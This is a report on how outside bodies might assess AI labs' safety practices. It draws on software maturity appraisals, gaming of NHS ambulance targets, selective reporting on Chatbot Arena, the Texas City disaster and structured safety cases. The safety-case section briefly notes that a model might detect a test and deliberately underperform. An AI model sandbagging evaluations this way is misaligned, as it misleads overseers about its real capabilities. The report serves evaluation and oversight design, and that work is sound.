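The model has 18 key process areas: six at level 2, seven at level 3, two at level 4 and three at level 5. One goal of project planning, for example, is to document estimates for use in planning and tracking. One practice that supports this goal is estimating the software's size by a written procedure. A company may reach the goal in another way, but if its method clearly differs from the model's, the appraisal team must record why it accepted or rejected that method. Much of the appraisal is therefore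 expert judgment, even though the result is a single number.

The purpose of the visit also affects what people tell the team. Paulk and colleagues distinguish assessments, which a company uses to improve itself, from evaluations, which help a customer choose a contractor. Assessments are collaborative and depend on staff openly raising problems. Evaluations are more like audits, because money depends on the result. A regulator's appraisal of an AI lab would be much closer to an evaluation, so the regulator should expect more guarded answers.

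According to the CMMI Institute, which took over the model, CMMI has three classes of appraisal, and only class A, the most demanding, gives an official maturity level. Carnegie Mellon University (2003) estimated that one expert would spend 5 to 15 days on site for this type of benchmarking appraisal, plus planning time. A frontier lab could probably fit that between launches.

### Why one gap can cost a level

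A company reaches a maturity level only if it meets every goal in every process area at that level and the levels below it. SaferAI's weighted averages, by contrast, let a strong score make up for a weak one.

Imagine two labs that an assessor appraises on the 13 areas of levels 2 and 3:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 areas satisfied | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Level 3 areas satisfied | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
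| Share of all 13 areas | 92% | 62% |
| Maturity level | 1 | 2 |

Lab A is far ahead on an average but a level behind under the CMM's rule. Whether the rule is sensible here depends on which area Lab A fails. If it lacks quality assurance, nobody is checking that its staff follow the other twelve sets of procedures, and it is reasonable to doubt all of them. If it only manages its subcontractors badly, level 1 seems harsh. A lab that satisfied none of the 13 areas would also be at level 1. The profile from the last step of the appraisal shows the difference, so an outside body should ask for it as well as the level.

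Paulk and colleagues defend the strict order by arguing that advanced practices fail under stress when the basic ones are missing. Peer review, for example, can't be fully effective if project managers cancel it whenever the schedule slips. They accept that a level 1 company can gain from peer review or other higher-level practices, but argue that it won't get their full benefit.

The institute hadn't always used this rule. The 1987 method rated companies by the percentage of their questionnaire answers at each level, according to Paulk and Garcia's *The Impact of Evolving the Capability Maturity Model to Version 1.1* (1994). Some companies had built their whole improvement programme around turning "No" answers into "Yes", and Paulk and Garcia warned that these companies would find the new model a formidable challenge.

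The 1993 revision also made the goals easier to rate by generally removing subjective words such as "effective" and moving phrases like "realistic plans" into the introductions. Two appraisers are more likely to agree on whether a plan exists than on whether it is realistic. But customers need the plan to be realistic, and Paulk and Garcia admitted that the change could hide the model's purpose. They worried that companies intent on a good score would lose sight of it. Anyone writing an AI version would face the same choice between "the lab tests for dangerous abilities by a written procedure", which is easy to verify, and "the lab's tests would find dangerous abilities", which is what the public needs to know.

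### Narrow scopes and generous readings

The clearest documented abuse is leaving out process areas that the model requires. In a notice to appraisers, the CMMI Institute reported that this had happened in a growing number of level 3 appraisals. For instance, some lead appraisers had excused projects from developing requirements on the grounds that "the customer gives me the requirements". The institute called this unacceptable. A sampled project must carry out, or plan to carry out, every project-related area within the scope of the level.

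Its remedy was to leave such projects out of the organisational unit. This keeps the level accurate for the remaining projects, but it also shrinks the unit, and a customer who hears only "level 3" won't know that. At an AI lab, the unit might cover the team behind the main chatbot and leave out the models that researchers use internally, which can be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

A company that chooses the unit and its projects can also put forward its best teams and then advertise their level as if it covered the whole firm. Paulk and colleagues identified part of this problem in 1993, warning that appraisals of a division and of one product line within it could give different results, and that comparing them without knowing the scope was "problematic". If the company also chooses and pays the lead appraiser, the appraiser has a financial reason to accept a flattering sample.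 The existence of these weaknesses doesn't show how often companies have exploited them.

Later rules reduce the room for selection. *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* (2012), a tutorial on CMMI appraisals, describes sampling factors, the differences between projects that a sample must reflect, such as location or type of work. Coverage rules then set which documents and staff statements the team needs for each sampled part of the organisation. Customers can check a company's claim on a public website that lists appraisal results. As a further protection, ISD's *Lessons Learned Conducting High Maturity SCAMPIs* (2004) gives an external leader and a majority of external team members as typical goals for a class A appraisal.

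None of this helps much if the appraisers misunderstand the practice they are rating. *High Maturity* (Young, Stoddard and Konrad, 2007), a presentation for the Software Engineering Institute, sets "bad" readings of the level 4 and 5 practices beside "good" ones. In one bad reading, "variation" means the difference between two items, but the maturity model uses the word in its statistical sense. A lab that made this mistake could compare its new AI model's test score with the old one's and believe it was managing variation, without measuring how much the score changes when it runs the same test twice.

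### Do companies at higher levels write better software?

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products that the firm developed at higher maturity had better quality. The more mature processes required more effort, but the better quality more than made up for it, so development took less time and effort overall.

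*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier report on this research, describes the design in more detail. The firm's systems integration division wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996 while improving its processes. The researchers measured quality by the defects that the developers and then the customer found in testing. Their regressions controlled for the size of each product and for either its complexity or the vagueness of its requirements. A 1% rise in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. Each round of process improvement raised quality by less than the one before.

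Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, report the main effect as a 1.589% rise in quality for each 1% rise in maturity. Taken literally, this means that moving from level 1 to level 2, which doubles the maturity number, multiplies quality by 2^1.589, or about 3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 multiplies it by 1.5^1.589, or about 1.9. But Paulk and colleagues describe the levels as an ordinal scale, meaning that the numbers give only an order, so the direction of the result is much more trustworthy than the multiples.

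For AI labs, the number of defects matters less than their severity. Hewlett-Packard ran a programme to cut defects per line of code, and the number of critical and serious defects, by a factor of ten. After nine years, defects per line of code had fallen sixfold, but the number of critical and serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) cite this case in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* and ask whether process improvement mainly removes the easy mistakes.

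They examined 7,545 defects in one inventory system of 7.7 million lines, which a systems integration division built over twenty years while climbing from level 1 to level 5. For an average project, each extra level went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share of defects that were severe, among those found before the customer accepted the software. Among defects that users found later, the fall was about 14 points. The benefit varied a good deal between projects, as these shares of severe defects before acceptance show:

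| Type of project | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the requirements were vague, the maturity level made little difference to the severity of defects found before acceptance. Harter and colleagues reason that a disciplined process is less useful when nobody is clear about what the software should do. The lesson for AI is therefore uncertain. Training and releasing a frontier model is a large and complex project, the sort that gained most from maturity, but "the model must not help anyone cause a catastrophe" is a much vaguer requirement than any for an inventory system.

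Other companies report even bigger gains. Agrawal and Chari report that defects in one Motorola software unit fell from 890 to about 126 per million lines of code as the unit rose from level 2 to level 5. At General Dynamics Decision Systems, rework fell from 23.2% to 6.8% between levels 2 and 5, and customer-reported defects fell from 3.20 to 0.19 per thousand lines, according to *Some Software Process Improvement References*, a bibliography by the software consultant Karl Wiegers.

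### The companies that climb

Companies aren't assigned to levels at random, which weakens all these figures. A company that spends years working towards level 5 probably has money, patient managers and steady customers, and it might have written better software than its rivals anyway. Companies are also more likely to publish good results than bad ones. The 37 projects in Agrawal and Chari's own study came from four firms that agreed to share their data, out of 141 at level 5 worldwide. The researchers found that software size was the only factor that significantly affected all three of effort, time and defects, and they credit high maturity with evening out the effects of the others. But they had no lower-level projects to compare, so they couldn't show that these companies would have been less consistent at level 2.

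Following one company over time avoids comparing different companies, but a lot can change at a company in twenty years. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter checked several other explanations, including team experience and staff turnover, and found no significant effect. The division also used the same programming language throughout. However, their equations have no separate term for time, so better tools or growing familiarity with the system could look like an effect of maturity. The division fell from level 3 back to level 2 in its thirteenth year, and the researchers report that the share of severe defects was higher when the level was lower. Steady improvement over time wouldn't produce that pattern, though a single drop is weak evidence.

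Most research on software process improvement is weaker. In *Evaluation and Measurement of Software Process Improvement*, Unterkalmsteiner, Gorschek and colleagues (2011) reviewed 148 papers and found that 49% relied on comparing results before and after a change. Few of the papers properly considered what else might have caused the difference.

In 1973 Richard Nolan looked at the computing budgets of three firms and proposed that every computing department passes through four stages. The theory got into textbooks before researchers tested it properly. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes a later review that found most of the theory's testable claims had failed, partly because the supposed signs of maturity didn't rise together. Critics accused the Software Engineering Institute of repeating the mistake by putting the CMM into use before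 testing it.

El Emam and Goldenson, who worked at Canada's National Research Council and the Software Engineering Institute itself, agree that there was little evidence at the start. They argue that by 1999 there was a good deal, and that it supported assessments as a tool for improvement. Using assessments this way is easier to defend than using a level to decide which of two companies is safer. If an appraisal finds that nobody at a company checks its test results, the company can fix the problem whether or not the five levels are in the right order.

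### Ladders for safety culture

Other industries have borrowed the five levels to describe safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how people in an organisation deal with danger. The *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, traces the idea from software to offshore oil and gas and then to rail. In one version, the levels from lowest to highest are emerging, managing safety, involving staff, cooperating and continual improvement.

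Assessors usually assign a company a maturity level by asking people about it. For example, Filho, Andrade and Marinho (2010), in *A safety culture maturity model for petrochemical companies in Brazil*, wrote a questionnaire on five aspects of organisational safety, with answers that corresponded to one of five levels. A questionnaire can reveal what a software appraisal would miss, such as whether workers expect trouble for reporting a mistake. But it measures only what people are willing to say, and staff who fear punishment for bad news may also give favourable answers to a questionnaire from management.

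Researchers have done little to test whether maturity models work. *Maturity models and safety culture* (Filho and Waterson, 2018) found that most studies describe a company's culture and make limited attempts to test whether the results are reliable or valid. *A Critical Review of Safety Culture Maturity Model Tools* (Mulyasari, Ciptomulyono and Sudiarno, 2023) reviewed 52 articles and reached a similar conclusion. An outside body could still use a maturity model to start a conversation with a lab's staff about who feels able to object to a launch, but it would be hard to justify using one to rank labs.

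### Maturity models for AI

Several maturity models already cover related subjects. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) lists, among others, the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and a cybersecurity model from the Department of Energy. Either could help assess how well a lab protects its models from theft, a subject the AI Safety Index leaves out.

The paper itself proposes a maturity model based on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It suits a maturity model because it describes activities that an organisation should keep up over time, and an appraiser can check how consistently people carry them out. But it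 covers everything from hiring software to chatbots, so an appraiser would need to add much more specific practices for testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

No one seems to have published a trial of this or any other AI maturity model on a frontier lab, so nobody can say whether a lab at level 3 is less likely to release a dangerous model than one at level 2.

A small trial could begin with known failures, such as Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier. Appraisers who hadn't heard about the gap could examine the company's records from just before it opened, along with records for safeguards that worked, and rate how well the company was monitoring each safeguard. If they rated the faulty classifier's monitoring as highly as the rest, the maturity model would have missed an important weakness.

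## How numeric indicators are gamed, and how to notice

When a company's reputation or a manager's job depends on a number, people have a reason to raise it in whatever way is cheapest. Doing the work better is often not the cheapest way. Suppose a regulator says that an AI model must pass 95% of its safety tests before release, and a lab's model passes only 85 out of 100. The lab could make the model safer, or it could use one of these methods:

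| How the number improves | What the lab might do |
|---|---|
| Neglecting what isn't measured | Move researchers from studying new dangers to getting the model through the listed tests |
| Redefining or misreporting data | Relabel the failed tests as "exploratory" so that they don't count, or record failures as passes |
| Choosing which results to disclose | Run every test ten times and report the best run |
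| Meeting the letter of a criterion | Add 200 easy tests, so that the model passes 285 out of 300 |
| Persuading the scorer to change it | Convince the regulator that the hardest tests are out of date |

Recording a failure as a pass is the only one of these methods that is plainly a lie. The other methods can be hard to tell from good practice, because tests do go out of date and some really are exploratory.

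### The eight-minute ambulance target

The English health service provides some of the best evidence on gaming. The government gave hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, an annual rating of zero to three stars from 2001, and ambulance trusts from 2002. Newspapers printed the ratings, and chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). One of the main targets for ambulance trusts was to reach 75% of category A calls, the ones that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes.

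Reported performance in England improved quickly. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three trusts met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without star ratings, and their ambulances reached fewer than 60% of the most urgent calls in time. But the improvement in England was narrow. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and only one trust a year reached 75% of them within eight minutes.

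Some of the reported improvement came from altered records. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service, found that staff at one trust had "corrected" response times from more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then analysed the records of every English ambulance trust and found similar corrections at about a third of them.

The inspectors found these corrections from the distribution of response times. Normally the number of calls falls gradually, with some noise, as the response time gets longer. The suspect trusts had too many calls just under eight minutes and too few just over. To test this, the inspectors fitted a regression to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, used it to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. If the regression predicts 500 calls, with a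 95% prediction interval of 440 to 560, and the trust recorded only 300, chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall. The test is better at detecting a problem than at measuring its size, because the altered calls also inflate the counts used to make the prediction.

One trust's recorded times spiked at every whole minute because its staff had entered many of them by hand, to the nearest minute. An inspector who looked only at the eight-minute mark could have wrongly accused the staff of fraud.

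The commission estimated that the most dramatic corrections to response times improved a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the star ratings led to substantial real improvement. However, the 6% covers only altered times, and trusts could also change which calls counted. Each trust decided what belonged in category A, and the proportion of emergency calls put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Suppose a trust gets 100 category A calls and reaches 65 of them in time. If it moves 14 of the late calls into a lower category, its score rises from 65% to 76% (65 out of 86), and it meets the target without reaching anyone sooner.

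Staff at many trusts alleged that this was happening, but the commission found hard evidence only once. In 2006, after whistleblowers at one trust contacted the health service's fraud investigators, a government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the time the ambulance had taken.

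### Patients outside the targets

Hospitals had a target to deal with emergency department patients within four hours. In 2004–05 the official figure was 96%, but in a survey of patients it was 77%. Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals improved the official figure. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when performance was measured. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident it could see them within four hours, which also kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

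The most harmful kind of gaming was neglecting work that nobody measured. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood point out that when a target is reported as met, the government can't tell which of four things has happened. The service may be good in every area. It may have improved where the government measures it and got worse elsewhere. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact. They also suspect that gaming spreads, because managers who report honestly see others rewarded for reporting dishonestly.

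Nobody systematically audited the figures, so there is no reliable estimate of how common gaming was. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found it at 7% to 33% of the organisations they examined. Ministers had little incentive to look for gaming, because finding it would have undermined the good results they were announcing. An outside body that publicly claimed credit for rising scores at AI labs would have the same conflict of interest.

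### Texas City

A number can also mislead people when nobody is gaming it. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and then exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The operator's screen also showed how much product was leaving the unit but not how much liquid was going in.

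BP's managers made a similar mistake about the safety of their refineries. After the disaster, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined the company's safety culture. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and had wrongly taken this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Better handrails and protective clothing can reduce injuries from falls and burns without fixing a faulty level gauge.

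The panel accepted that the fall in injuries was real. BP's mistake was to treat one kind of safety as evidence of another.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, even though the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The Chemical Safety Board's investigator also said that OSHA had too few qualified inspectors, so a better indicator wouldn't have been enough on its own.

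AI labs have frequent minor failures and rare catastrophic ones. A lab could steadily reduce the number of rude or false answers its chatbot gives while its protection against theft of the model gets worse. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on standard safety benchmarks, and says readers should treat good results as a minimum, not a complete assessment.

### Meta's 27 private models

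The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns capability rankings, not safety practice. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organisers had let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 models in one month before it released Llama 4.

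Picking the highest of 27 models' scores inflates the result even if no model is better than the others, because every score includes some random error and the highest tends to be a lucky one. If the models are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. With three models, the limit that Singh and colleagues suggest for private testing at any one time, it would be about 8 points too high.

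In practice the models probably differed, so some of the advantage may have come from picking a better one. That would be legitimate if the company released the same model to the public, but Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee this.

Some companies also had much more chance to learn what Chatbot Arena's voters like. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

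Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than rivals' models. They disclose this, and say that Cohere tested models privately only as part of the study.

None of this shows that Meta manages risk badly, but labs could select safety test scores in a similar way. A lab that wants to show its model can't help build a weapon could run the test in several ways and publish only the lowest score. That score would tend to be too low for the same reason that the best Chatbot Arena score is too high.

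### Have AI labs gamed their safety scores?

No one seems to have shown that a lab falsified information for a safety scorecard or persuaded a scorecard's makers to relax a criterion. So far, the evidence is limited to a broken promise, some weakened commitments and plenty of opportunity to game scorecards.

xAI broke a promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card. A month later, in August 2025, it published a new version of its framework. SaferAI gave that version 75%, the joint highest mark, for its commitment to tell the public about the risks of xAI's models. Nobody has shown that xAI made its promises to get a better score, so this isn't evidence of gaming. Its overall score of 16% also suggests that it wasn't trying hard to impress SaferAI.

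The scores give companies a reason to make promises they may not keep, as Stelling and colleagues warn. On 24 of their 65 criteria, a company outside the five that lead in AI capabilities got the best mark. The leading companies might have something to learn from the others, or the others might find it easier to publish ambitious policies because they are under less pressure to carry them out. Only someone who can check what these companies do could tell which explanation is right.

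Scorecard makers also advise the companies they score. Cumming (2025) says in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the Future of Life Institute's index gives each company recommendations for improving its practices and "their resulting scores". This advice is a sensible way to encourage improvement, but a company could follow it on paper and change nothing else. SaferAI's help in writing G42's framework creates a similar risk, because a company can learn from its scorer exactly what the scorer wants to read.

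Several companies have weakened their commitments since the first scorecards appeared. Two of them did so while SaferAI was assessing them:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
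| Google DeepMind | Its safety cases "will be updated" | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | One danger threshold is AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

These changes all lowered the companies' marks, so they can't have been attempts to game SaferAI's scorecard. They are a different problem for scorecard makers, who hope companies will want to protect their scores. These two either didn't care about losing marks or cared more about something else.

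One possible reason is that California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Scorecards reward bold, specific promises, but the risk of a fine for breaking them gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. Nobody has shown that this is why xAI or Google DeepMind changed their wording, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could simplify a public document while improving its internal practice. Neither company explained its changes clearly. Anthropic, by contrast, published its reasons at length when, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute had graded Anthropic two months earlier, but there is no evidence that the grade influenced the decision.

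A company can also avoid giving a bad answer by not answering. When xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, it may have had something to hide or may not have bothered, and an assessor shouldn't assume either.

The Welsh ambulance service missed its target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls in eight minutes, so the target was lowered to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. A chart showing only whether the service met its current target would have hidden these reductions. An assessor who relaxes a criterion for AI labs should therefore keep publishing results against the old one for a while.

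### Signs an assessor can check

Each of these signs is a reason to look more closely. All of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just inside a limit | Rounding, or real extra effort near the limit | The full distribution and the original logs |
| A definition changes and the figure improves | The new definition is better | Figures under both definitions for the same period |
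| A good score sits beside a serious incident | The incident was bad luck or outside the score's scope | What the lab's records showed before the incident |
| Some results are missing | Confidentiality, or a test that didn't work | A list of every test the lab started |
| Official figures look better than what staff or users report | The two sources asked different questions | The complete records for a random sample of cases |

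Bunching is the easiest of these signs to test for statistically, but the test needs a lot of data. An ambulance trust records thousands of calls, while a lab may release only a few major models a year. The test would therefore suit things a lab does often, such as answering reports of misuse or fixing security flaws. If a lab's last three models all scored just below a danger threshold, an assessor would do better to read each model's test logs.

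Bunching can also reflect real work. Many emergency patients left hospital just before the four-hour limit, and some of them had probably been seen sooner because the limit was close. The target was meant to speed up care in this way, although it may have made other patients wait longer. In the ambulance records, however, staff had changed the times afterwards. The original logs are the best way to tell real work from altered records.

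Changed definitions are easier to find in public documents. An assessor can save every version of a lab's framework and compare them line by line, as SaferAI's researchers did. Labs could make this easier by publishing a list of changes with reasons, but many don't.

When a lab has good scores despite a bad incident, it is most useful for the assessor to ask whether the scores could have revealed the problem. Bevan and Hood give the example of Bristol Royal Infirmary, where very high death rates among children after heart surgery became a national scandal. These deaths would not have affected the hospital's star rating, because the ratings didn't count them. If Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a misuse filter wouldn't have lowered its score on a scorecard, that scorecard isn't measuring whether safeguards work.

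Staff often know about gaming before statisticians do. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, which found that inspectors nearly always get a useful tip from staff during a visit. An assessor who visits a lab should therefore leave time to talk privately with the people who produce the figures.

### Defences, and what they cost

The most obvious defence is to audit the data. Auditors visited 41 English hospital trusts in 2002 and found errors in at least one reported waiting-time figure at 19 of them, but deliberate misreporting at only three. Most of the wrong figures may be honest mistakes, so audits are worth doing even where nobody is cheating.

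Audits are better at finding gaming than at stopping it. The 2003 inspection named the Wiltshire ambulance trust among the worst offenders for altering response times, yet between April 2005 and July 2006, its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls. The trust had changed its leadership at least twice in between, but managers' jobs still depended on the target and the records were still easy to alter. A lab could make its records harder to alter by using software that automatically logs each test result and every later change.

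Auditing can also make figures from different years hard to compare. England's national figure for performance on ambulance response times fell in 2006 because statisticians had corrected the data from the six trusts with inaccurate records. Anyone unaware of the correction would have thought that ambulances had become slower. The fairest solution is to correct the earlier years as well, if the original records still exist.

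Another defence is to keep some of the test secret. Bevan and Hood suggest that the people being assessed should know how the assessment works but not exactly what the assessors will check or when. Assessors would publish those details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. They expect this to reduce gaming without ending it, but they don't report a trial. The Chatbot Arena experiment supports the idea indirectly, because it shows how much a model can gain from training on questions like those in the test.

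Secrecy suits some criteria better than others. An assessor can reasonably test a model with secret questions, or choose at random which of a lab's records to inspect, but it would be unfair to mark a lab down for not publishing a commitment that nobody had told it to publish. Secret tests also require outsiders to trust the tester. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, counts any organisation that hides some or all of how it tests models as a private evaluator. If such an organisation writes a bad question or favours a client, outsiders will struggle to notice.

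Changing the items each year makes them harder to prepare for, but it also makes the totals harder to compare from year to year, as happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute instead carried over 35 of its 37 indicators. This makes it much easier to follow a company over time but lets companies predict most of the indicators in the next edition.

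An assessor could combine fixed and new items, for example by keeping 80 items the same and replacing 20 each year. The new items would help check whether a trend on the fixed ones reflects real improvement. If a lab's score rose by 15 points on the fixed items but did not rise on new items of similar difficulty, the lab has probably got better at those particular items and not at what the test is meant to measure. It is hard, though, to write new items that match the old ones in difficulty.

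A third defence is to pair indicators so that gaming one makes the other look worse or leaves it unchanged. Bevan and Hamblin wanted ambulance trusts to report both their response times and how often patients' circulation returned after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve but the second figure doesn't, someone should ask why. For AI labs, an assessor could pair the average time taken to report an incident with the number of incidents reported. A lab that improved its average by no longer counting its slowest cases as incidents would then show a suspicious fall in reported incidents.

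After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the Chemical Safety Board recommended a version of this, calling on BP's executives to use both leading and lagging indicators of process safety (*Recommendations Status Change Summary*). Twenty years later, the board listed the development and tracking of safety indicators among the industry's significant advances (Safety+Health, *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*). This shows that companies have adopted the idea, but we don't know from it how many accidents the indicators have prevented. Pairing a new indicator with an old one does little harm to comparability, since the old one can continue unchanged.

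Assessors can deal with selective reporting more directly by requiring disclosure of every result. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently, including those of private models. A regulator could ask a lab to register each dangerous-capability test before running it and then account for every one. Some results would have to stay confidential because they could help an attacker, but the regulator could still see how many tests there were and whether the published results were typical.

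Accurate data doesn't fix a badly chosen target. Years after the star ratings had ended, English ambulance services were sending several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived within eight minutes. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, one in four vehicles was stood down before arriving, while patients whose calls had no target sometimes waited for hours. An audit could have confirmed all the response times without revealing either problem.

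## How experts build and review a structured safety argument

Detailed safety rules have much the same weakness as published indicators. A company knows exactly what the inspector will check, so it can satisfy the inspector and do nothing else. British regulators ran into this problem decades ago and began asking companies in several dangerous industries to explain in writing why their operations were safe.

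### Why Britain moved away from detailed rules

Until the 1970s, British safety law consisted largely of requirements for particular machines and workplaces. A government committee led by Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that there was too much of this law. People had come to think of safety as a list of rules that somebody else wrote and enforced, and the rules went out of date faster than the authorities could revise them. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gave employers a general duty to protect people as far as was "reasonably practicable", and let employers decide much of the detail.

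Nuclear operators already had to justify the safety of their plants to inspectors when large chemical sites came under a similar requirement in the 1980s. Offshore oil operators came under one only after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988. An official inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found the inspections too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. In 1990 he recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992.

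AI changes faster than oil platforms do. A 2023 rule requiring labs to check a chatbot's answers would barely apply to today's AI agents, which can work on their own for hours.

Safety cases are harder to inspect, though. Anyone with a rulebook can check for a guard rail, but the reader of a safety case has to judge the reasoning of engineers who know the plant better and want approval. Some safety cases have been little more than paperwork, including the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

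### The parts of a safety case

Testing alone can't show that a very rare failure is rare enough. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, where catastrophic failures should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Regulators certify airliners anyway, because they also have good reasons to think the design contains very few critical faults. A safety case sets out reasons like these so that others can challenge them.

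A case in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, consists of claims, argument and evidence. The top claim is what the developer wants others to accept, such as that a system is safe for a certain use. Narrower subclaims support it, and each argument step includes a written explanation of why a claim follows from the subclaims beneath it. The case rests on evidence, meaning observations, measurements and experiments, and on assumptions, which the developer openly takes for granted. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine part of the case if it were right.

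Arguing from evidence usually takes two steps, because a test rarely measures exactly what the reader wants to know. Suppose a model solves 12 out of 100 hacking exercises. The first step is to establish that the model got this result under the stated conditions, which is a claim about what Bloomfield and Rushby call "something measured". The second is to argue that a model with this result would be little use to real attackers, which is a claim about "something useful". The second claim can be false even if the first is true.

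A developer who splits a claim into parts also needs a side-claim that the parts leave nothing out. For example, if a case addresses each hazard separately, the side-claim is that the developer has found all the hazards and considered how they might combine.

### Can this model help cyberattackers?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model isn't able to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They take the claims from an earlier template, and the top of the argument looks like this:

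- **Top claim:** "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk."
  - **Subclaim 1:** Even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting.
  - **Subclaim 2:** "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks."

To support the first subclaim, a lab would need a list of the attackers it is worried about and what each might want help with. It would then need test results on those tasks, including a trial in which some people have the model and others have only existing tools. Because the subclaim includes the words "even without safeguards", the lab also has to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since a model that refuses to help may still be able to.

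The second subclaim needs different evidence, since nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet. The lab could give security researchers plenty of time and good tools to test whether the model can discover unknown weaknesses in software set aside for the purpose. It should also check whether its own staff have seen the model do this in their daily work. Even if nobody finds an example, that can't establish that there is no risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a very strong claim and a weaker one, such as a limit on the probability of a certain amount of damage. An argument for the weaker claim may be easier to trust.

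An outside reviewer should raise at least two defeaters.

One objection is that the tests didn't bring out the model's full ability. The testers may have used poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability. The lab could answer this by having an independent team try to get better results, and by showing that scores level off as testers put in more effort. If scores are still climbing when the budget runs out, the tests haven't reached the model's full ability.

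The other is that the tests don't resemble what attackers do. A model might fail to carry out a whole attack but save an experienced group weeks of routine work, which a test of beginners would miss. To answer this, the lab would need people who investigate real attacks to compare the exercises with their own cases. If they found a type of work that the exercises left out, subclaim 1 would lack support until the lab tested the model on that work.

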